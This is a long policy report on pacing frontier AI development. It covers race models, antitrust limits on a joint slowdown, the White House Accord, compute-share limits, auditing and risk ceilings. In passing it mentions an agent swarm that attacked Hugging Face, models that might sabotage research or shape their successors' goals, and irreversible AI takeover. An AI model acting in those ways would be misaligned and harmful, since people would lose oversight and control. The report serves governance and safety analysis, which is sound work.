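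A lower risk weakens the argument without overturning it. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a company acting alone requires a month of delay to remove a 1.7% chance of catastrophe instead of 8.3%, and a common rule lowers the total chance to 3.8%. Below about 11.8%, Gan's method of fitting the contest fails, because impatience and indifference to rivals' danger would make companies exceed the assumed speed even without a prize. They would still race, but at 5%, a month of delay is worth only 0.31%, barely more than the 0.25% the companies would require if they acted together. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although those are not estimates for a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous.

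The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Packing the same danger into less time makes each month at a dangerous level worse, so companies gain more by hurrying through. A company whose rivals chose 50% would then do better either by nearly stopping or by going as fast as possible. When Gan kept the strength of the contest at 0.075 and shortened the takeoff to nine months, the companies put 95% of their computing into research and finished in seven months, with a 77% chance of catastrophe. A short takeoff therefore undermines the way Gan set up the baseline, but a common rule still reduced the chance of catastrophe to about 10%.

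The contest's share of the danger is harder to determine because it depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and a common rule. But if each company first has to take into account all the danger its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest and the companies' disregard for some of the danger they add multiply each other, so a policy that weakened either one would slow the race considerably, even without a speed limit.

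### When companies can respond to each other

In Gan's model, companies choose a speed once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint by slowing down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment. In this model, safety advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the leading company's AI is ahead of safety. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

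Whether the companies can hold to a safe pace depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, a the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as a single hazard rate and found three cases:

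- Below (1 − g)(a − b), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace forever, and racing is stable.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

With g = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one of the paper's examples the hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so either outcome is possible. A company slightly ahead of a rival that never slows would earn about 1.5% less by letting the rival catch up than by racing on. That small difference is enough to keep it racing. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, both would do better by pacing.

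The strongest theoretical argument against needing a common rule is that companies that care only about profit can restrain each other without a government if racing is dangerous enough. Each knows that the other will resume racing if it cheats. A rule could still help at moderate levels of danger, where companies might otherwise settle into racing simply because they expect it.

If the danger is low, both companies make more money by racing than by slowing down together, so there is no dilemma to solve. The harm a disaster would do to everyone else might still justify a rule, but the government should then expect the companies to oppose it.

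The two models also differ on the effect of faster safety progress. In Gan's model, companies race harder when safety research becomes more productive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies that keep level with safety give up less growth. But racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

### What companies know about each other

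Restraint of this kind requires each company to notice when another speeds up. If companies can hide a new model until they release it, one can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh found that in the middle range, pacing fails once the delay before release exceeds a certain length. They suggest that embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors working inside a company, could shorten the time that progress stays hidden. Shortening that time would be useful even without a legal limit on speed.

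In *Racing to Ruin*, the same economists studied companies that can stop but cannot start again. If each company knows immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain, because a company that stops first falls behind while its rival continues unaware. Both may also do so if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. When trust is moderate, finding out faster can make the outcome worse, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A binding rule would reduce the need for trust, as long as the companies believed that the government would enforce it.

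Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that learns a rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. But *Racing to the Precipice* gives each team only one decision, so teams can use information to compete but not to reward restraint. The later models seem closer to the situation of companies that watch each other for years. Still, if nothing limited the companies' speed, an inspector who published how close they were might make the race worse. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to a similar danger when a company discovers it is losing.

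Gan also considered complete openness. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added. In the model, they would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule, even though nobody limited their speed. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. A security standard meant to keep research secret would also prevent complete openness.

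### More companies, more danger?

In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder. With another rival, others hold more of the total chance of winning, so each company has more to gain by racing. Each company also accounts for a smaller part of the total danger.

| Companies | Value of a month needed to slow alone | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
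|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures are based on the assumption that adding a company does not make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. If each new company adds its own danger, each may slow down as the industry grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

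Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms put less of it into safety and more into speed. Beyond a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect the AI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win. That could explain why company leaders warn about AI while spending billions to build it. Firms also have a selfish reason to want common rules, which would relieve the pressure to cut safety.

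Armstrong and colleagues' model has an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than taking risks, adding teams makes a disaster less likely. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues still generally advised encouraging teams to merge.

Market size also affects which rules would help. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings the AI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it also lowers the chance of catastrophe, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above that size, it raises the chance. A limit on each company's computing could therefore make a small industry less safe if companies responded by cutting safety research. A limit on the share of computing that goes to capability research,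 the kind of rule Gan modeled, would not force companies to make that cut.

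## Can the companies slow down together without a government rule?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that care only about profit can hold each other to a safe pace just by watching each other, if racing is dangerous enough. Real companies would probably have to talk first, at least to agree on what counts as slowing down, and talks between competitors about how much to produce are highly suspect under American law.

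### Amodei's three steps

Amodei set out the most prominent plan for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

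He also thinks time is short. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank.
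2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. On the second step, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The main legal challenge is antitrust law.

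Enforcement is another reason to involve the government. In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for lifting it and someone to adjudicate, and that each company must be able to verify that the others have stopped. The companies could hire an outsider to verify this. But courts do not enforce illegal contracts, so if the agreement broke antitrust law, the other companies would have little legal recourse against one that cheated.

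### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explained how it might apply to AI. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output.

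A joint pause looks a lot like a cartel's agreement to limit output, and it benefits the companies in much the same way. If three companies agree not to release a more capable model for six months, customers wait longer for a better product, while each company keeps selling its current model without worrying that a rival will make it obsolete.

Agreeing to slow research instead of releases might still raise antitrust problems. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

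The companies would reply that a slowdown protects the public. Felstead doubts that a court would accept this, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called their argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

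Felstead notes that AI's risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are neither buyers nor sellers, so a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test. The Court has also made exceptions before. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, which Felstead cites for the rule against limiting output, it weighed the benefits and harms of college football's television restrictions because a sports league can't exist without some joint rules, though it still struck the restrictions down. But an AI company would spend years in court before learning whether it qualified for such leniency. If it lost, it could owe three times the damage it had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

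The risk also depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead considered a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The table compares three versions of this scheme with a pause required by law.

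| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk | What holds a company to it |
|---|---|---|
| Each company, for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Public pressure |
| An auditor with a separate contract with each company | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still stops another's work | Its contract with the auditor |
| The companies, in a formal agreement | High, and possibly illegal per se | Whatever penalties they agree on |
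| Congress, by statute | Largely none | Government enforcement |

As Felstead points out, a pause works better if companies make firm commitments, notify and check on one another, and punish cheating. Those same terms would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Companies can be sued for coordinating a slowdown even if they sign nothing. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on September 21 that an antitrust suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, since several executives can separately conclude that AI is moving too fast. Still, a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated similar offers about prices as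 illegal invitations to collude, even when nobody accepted.

### What they can lawfully do together

Other kinds of safety cooperation carry less legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) discusses joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources. These need not reduce what anyone sells, so a court would be more likely to weigh their benefits, though fear of a lawsuit may still deter cautious companies. Federal law also gives joint research ventures some protection. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government in advance are generally liable only for actual damages. That protection would not easily extend to an agreement to do less research.

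The companies may also lobby together. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not generally prohibit competitors from jointly asking for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore ask Congress to limit how fast they develop AI, even though they might break the law if they agreed to the same limit themselves.

The legal risk of an industry body for testing models would depend on its powers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body in September that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Hassabis, which proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. A body that only published test results would probably be fairly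 safe legally. One that could block a member's release would raise the same legal questions as the shared auditor in the table. FINRA has its power because federal law requires most brokers to join and a government agency oversees it. Without such a law, an AI body could not make a reluctant company join.

### The fight over an exemption

AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Regulators can offer less than Congress. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department can change its mind, and the letter does not stop customers or states from suing. People who speak of an antitrust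 "waiver" may mean only a letter of this kind.

Congress could go further and protect the companies from private lawsuits. An article in Lawfare in March proposed safe harbors for safety cooperation, or a new law modeled on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. That exemption is a modest precedent, since companies that warn each other about hackers are not agreeing to limit what they produce. The Justice Department and the FTC have since opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead would like the guidance to explain when a pause could be judged under the rule of reason, but guidance would not bind a judge.

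The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to a Law360 headline. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). His point was that nobody needs Washington's permission, according to the summary in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

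Sacks is right about the law, because a company that slows down by itself has made no agreement with anyone. But the first company to slow down would still be at a disadvantage. In Gan's model, one company that nearly stopped its capability research achieved only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

Sacks would rather control AI through product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do, than through government approval. Constantin notes that Europe has chosen liability too, with strict rules starting on December 9. Liability is a serious alternative because it applies to every company without any agreement among them. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability is the weakest deterrent against the largest possible disasters.

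Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also oppose an exemption, but they are less content with the government's inaction. Writing in the Washington Monthly, they call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They evidently think useful talks can start without an exemption.

When competitors meet, antitrust lawyers usually insist on a written agenda and forbid any discussion of prices or unreleased products. Under those conditions, engineers could still compare ways of keeping an agent off the internet, but they could not easily agree on when to train or release the next model, which a pacing agreement would have to cover.

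Hanley and Rao have good reason to be suspicious, because an exemption broad enough to permit a slowdown might also let a few companies hold back better or cheaper products for their own benefit. Felstead is more sympathetic to a pause, but he also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Another advantage of such a law over an exemption is that the companies would not choose the limit themselves.

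### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company signers were Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Musk's signature is notable because xAI had been missing from *Pacing the Frontier*.

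Each company promised four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) set out:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
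2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It sets no penalty for breaking a promise. It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could keep every promise and still race as fast as it liked. The list of areas to monitor does not mention automated AI research, and the signatories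 start from the principle that every company is responsible for its own technology.

Trump's signature would not protect the companies if they used their meetings to discuss a slower pace. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that informal approval by government officials does not excuse an agreement that breaks the Sherman Act.

Reactions to the Accord depended on what people had wanted from it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, though it left questions open. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". The public may want more, since 55% of respondents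 in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by the January date. The pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire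 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors may also be in place a month before the companies have minimum standards to audit.

Still, getting all six companies to accept an outside auditor by the same date is an achievement, particularly since they include Meta and xAI. An auditor might find the kind of poor monitoring that preceded the Hugging Face incident. The audits will do less to help the companies trust one another, because under the Accord the results go to each company's own board, with no commitment to share them with rivals or the public.

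### What companies have done alone

OpenAI's pause is the clearest case of a company slowing down without waiting for its rivals. Axios reported that Altman called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause model training. He later told a podcast that OpenAI might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt to new capabilities. But the company paused only some of its training, and a pause after an accident is not an agreement to slow down permanently.

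The pause also did not stop OpenAI from competing in other ways. Basu reported that on the day of the Accord, the company presented new products intended to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. Altman said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A delay could relieve some pressure from shareholders, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

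Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators may be more useful to other companies. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, whereas an embedded team would already be there when something went wrong. If Anthropic allowed it, the team could also tell rivals whether Anthropic was keeping to a slower pace. But Anthropic's evaluators can't tell it what OpenAI or xAI is doing, so mutual restraint would require evaluators at the other companies too.

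### How far a promise binds

A company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in February with its promise to pause. Existing law gives such promises a little force. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, and investors can sue over misleading statements, which will matter more to Anthropic once it sells shares to the public. A company could face serious legal consequences if it secretly stopped monitoring its models while advertising that it still did, but it would generally be free to stop if it announced the change openly.

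Voluntary steps work best for inspection and testing, where a company can gain some trust without losing much time. They restrain speed much less well, because a company that keeps its promise to slow down falls behind competitors that made no promise. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in large training runs, but no company paused. The companies are more worried now, and some have acted on their own, but they still have no lawful way to hold a competitor to a slower pace. Auditors and embedded evaluators could still make a later speed limit easier to enforce, because they would already know how each company trains its models.

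## What limits on speed could a standard set, and how would they be checked?

A government could slow AI development by limiting the resources companies use, mainly computing power, or by limiting how dangerous their models may become. Inspectors can measure computing power fairly well, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Estimates of the danger itself would be a better guide, but no one knows how to make them reliably. Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026) that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice.

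The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments Gan used, had by then proposed four designs in *How to pace the US frontier*. Its staff developed them in about a week in August 2026 and called them tentative. They suggested starting with the simplest rule and moving to harder ones, using either the second or the third but not both.

| Limit | What inspectors check | When it slows a company most |
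|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | That no computing goes to improving models | Immediately |
| At least 70% of computing for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company divides its computing | From the start, mostly while models are relatively weak |
| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models do research work | Later, when newer models would speed up research most |
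| Risk ceiling of about 1% a month | The chance of catastrophe, as outside assessors estimate it | When the estimate nears the ceiling |

### A temporary pause

Under a pause, companies would stop improving their most capable models, including unreleased ones. The government could require them to use their chips only to run existing models for customers and to leave any spare chips idle. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose a pause with almost no preparation, because inspectors would only have to confirm that no training was happening. Companies could still stockpile training data for when the pause ended, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

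The simplest pause is also a poor use of the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumed that safety researchers with no computing of their own would learn at half their usual rate, mostly by studying models already in use. If they got the computing that capability research gave up, they would learn at about 2.2 times the usual rate. Inspectors would then have to check that work labeled safety research was not capability research.

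### Minimum shares of computing

The 70/25 rule leaves at most 5% of a company's computing for capability research, which includes training, experiments and running AI models as researchers. Suppose a company has a million identical chips and divides them as in an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). It uses 660,000 chips for capability research and 190,000 to serve customers. The other 150,000 are used for safety research or misuse monitoring, or sit idle. Under the 70/25 rule, the company would use 700,000 chips to serve customers, 250,000 for published safety research and 50,000 for capability research, a cut of 92% in capability research.

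The company could still return to its old research budget by buying more chips. If its total doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, 5% of the total would reach 660,000 chips after about 22 months. A fixed limit on the number of research chips would prevent this.

Under Gan's equations, cutting capability research from 50% of computing to 5% would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to about 33. The AI Futures Project expects some of the published safety research to improve capabilities too, by as much as devoting another 5% of computing to capability research would. The takeoff would then last about 28 months, reducing the delay by a third.

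#### Why publish the safety research

A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A method for understanding what happens inside a model may make the model safer and also help engineers make it more capable, and the company knows its own intentions far better than the regulator does. The AI Futures Project would get around this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of all work done with the share of resources set aside for safety. A company that used this share for capability research would be paying for work that benefits its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published its work, and outsiders could spot flagrant abuses.

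But companies might keep their best models and methods out of published experiments to protect their secrets, which would make the safety research less relevant to the most dangerous models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability research. Auditors could approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design. The share would rise to 25% only once the arrangement produced safety progress without too much capability progress.

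There is also a case for taking the extra computing for safety research from customers, whereas the 70/25 rule would more than triple their share in the example above. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, limited how much service customers could lose, counting delays to better models as part of the loss. Moving computing from customers to safety research, most of it early, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered that chance by at most one more percentage point. A government very reluctant to inconvenience customers might therefore gain little from a speed limit, while one willing to accept later models in return for less danger could gain much more.

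#### Hiding research from the auditors

A company could disguise capability research as customer service. For example, a colluding customer could use the company's models to produce training data and sell it back. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from their customers. Auditors would check that the customers were real, and whistleblowers might report cheating if the penalties were harsh.

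Dean and Larsen worked out how a company could account for the computing it uses for capability research. The company would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used, who started the job, and which model and data it involved. AI models and staff would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. An outside auditor would verify the report.

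Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version. They worry most about computing outside the company's own accounts and capability research labeled as something else. With further checks, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead them. As a share of all a company's computing, an error that size exceeds the entire 5% that the 70/25 rule leaves for capability research. It would matter less under the looser limit they now favor, a single cap of 15% on capability research. When they announced the plan, they estimated that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by about a year. In Gan's model, the same delay requires a cap of 7.7%.

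### Keeping new models out of AI research

Under the third design, a company could train a new model and sell it immediately, but could not use it for AI research until nine months after training ended. Customers would get each model before the company's researchers did, which would give the public more time to react to it. The delay would also postpone any chance for a model to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

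If AI assistance turns out not to speed up research much, a wait would slow companies little, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have less reason to object. If it does, the wait would have the most effect when progress is fastest. Nobody knows how large the effect would be. In Gan's model, companies would have to use AI models 21 months old to lengthen the takeoff period by one year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found a much stronger effect, with a wait of 60 to 90 days delaying the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

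An auditor could check a model's age using a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send this hash to an auditor, who could not reconstruct the model from it but could later confirm that a model in use was the one on file. Until a set number of days had passed, the company could continue training the model but could use the filed version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

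A fingerprint does not help if the company never files it and runs the model on unmonitored chips. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that waiting periods, though they do not limit computing, also need audited accounts of it. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research. An agent that repairs a company's database is probably not doing AI research, unless the database holds the results of training experiments.

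### A ceiling on risk

A limit on computing would still bind a company that had solved its safety problems, and it would let one with serious problems keep running a dangerous model as long as the company kept to the required shares of computing. The AI Futures Project's fourth design would instead limit the estimated chance that a company would cause an irreversible AI takeover in a coming period. Several outside organizations would get employee-level access to each company and estimate that chance, and the government would average their estimates, weighting some assessors more than others. A company over the limit could slow down, withdraw a model, monitor its agents more closely or switch to a safer design.

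The group's example is a limit of roughly 1% a month. It starts from the group's judgment that a strict safety regime could bring the total risk down to about 40%, which is a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − 0.40), or 0.511. Dividing that equally among three companies and 18 months gives

0.511 ÷ (3 × 18) = 0.95% a month for each company,

which rounds to 1%. However, 18 months is how long the takeoff would last at full speed. If companies slowed down enough to take 30 months, each could run only

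0.511 ÷ (3 × 30) = 0.57% a month.

If the regulator instead left the ceiling at 1% and all three companies stayed at it for 30 months, the total risk would be 59%. A monthly ceiling therefore limits the total only if the regulator lowers it as the takeoff gets longer. The 0.95% is also an average, and the AI Futures Project would set the maximum for any single month higher because it expects the early months to be safer than the later ones.

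Even 1% is a very high risk to allow by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project compares it with the Federal Aviation Administration's limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. Spread over a month, 1% is about one in 73,000 per hour, or nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the accident could permanently disempower humanity or kill everyone. Even so, the group thinks companies might find 1% extremely difficult to achieve. Assessors would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, without the failure rates that aircraft engineers can get by testing parts until they break.

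That uncertainty would let companies press the assessors to judge their models safe, and they might avoid tests likely to produce alarming results. In August the AI Futures Project's best guess was that a risk ceiling would be the ideal system if the government had time to prepare. By November it viewed the idea less favorably. Westover (2026) argued in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the project's blog, that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Westover thought companies would probably carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

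Westover also worried that such a rule would take effect too late. Gan's scenario supports this worry, because at full speed the three companies together do not exceed Gan's ceiling until month 13 of 18, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. As a stopgap, Westover would rather bar models less than six months old from AI research, or limit the computing a company devotes to AI research to 10% of what it used at the end of 2026. The second limit is fixed, so a company could not raise it by buying more chips.

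### Limiting both risk and delay

A government would probably want to limit delay as well as danger. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* limits the delay to each advance in capability to 12 months. In the paper's model, a regulator can fix the delay with a rule about shares of computing, or fix the risk with a ceiling. Whichever one it doesn't fix depends on how productive safety research is. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan asked how low it could be before no rule could keep both risk and delay within their limits.

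The calculation again uses the AI Futures Project's judgments:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits. (Gan set the ceiling at about 1.6% a month for each company.)
2. Reducing the danger that much means halving it 5.8 times.
3. If companies put all their computing into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.
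4. The companies have 30 months, the 18 they would take at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay.

There seems to be time to spare only if safety research is about as productive as Gan assumed. If it were less than 57% as productive, the research would take more than 30 months, and no rule could satisfy both limits.

Gan also found a plan that satisfies them, as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Companies do only safety research for the first year, then follow the full-speed development schedule a year late. Computing quadruples in that year, so they need only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

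Under that plan, customers get nothing for two and a half years, which no AI company could survive without a great deal of outside money. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumed, a plan with 7.5 months of preparation would also work, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the value they would otherwise get over five years. Since nobody knows which case applies, a law that set both limits would need to specify which one takes priority if companies cannot meet both.

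### Amodei's five principles

Amodei would rather tie speed to safety than limit computing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published on November 30, 2026, Amodei again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier with five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever it began training the model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
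2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model could not help improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. An agency could make the wait much longer.
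5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models could not pass certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match.

The fourth principle is a milder version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. The second and fifth could slow companies much more, depending on how an agency used them. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes those two together as close to a license to train. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

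For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered both capability thresholds and a limit on computing for capability research. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, not just for slowing down. Under thresholds, a company that solved its safety problems early could move ahead, while a limit on computing would hold it back as much as a careless rival. Thresholds also suit a company that considers itself good at safety.

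Amodei is right about the incentive, but an agency enforcing thresholds would have to measure both a model's capability and how well its developer has contained the danger. To enforce a limit on computing, it would need only a reliable record of how computing was used. Lifland prefers limits on computing for now, though he supports the first three principles and thinks the government should have the power to block models. He expects disputes over the government's decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he would rather have the government decide than the companies.

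### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has begun applying the fourth principle on a small scale. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step" in a passage quoted and attacked in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

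Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He imagined six more generations of Claude once AI began improving itself in earnest, for which the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland was less critical. He estimated that a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He also saw value in Anthropic trying the wait before a law makes every company do the same. Anthropic will find out, for instance, whether its staff can tell which uses of a model count as capability research.

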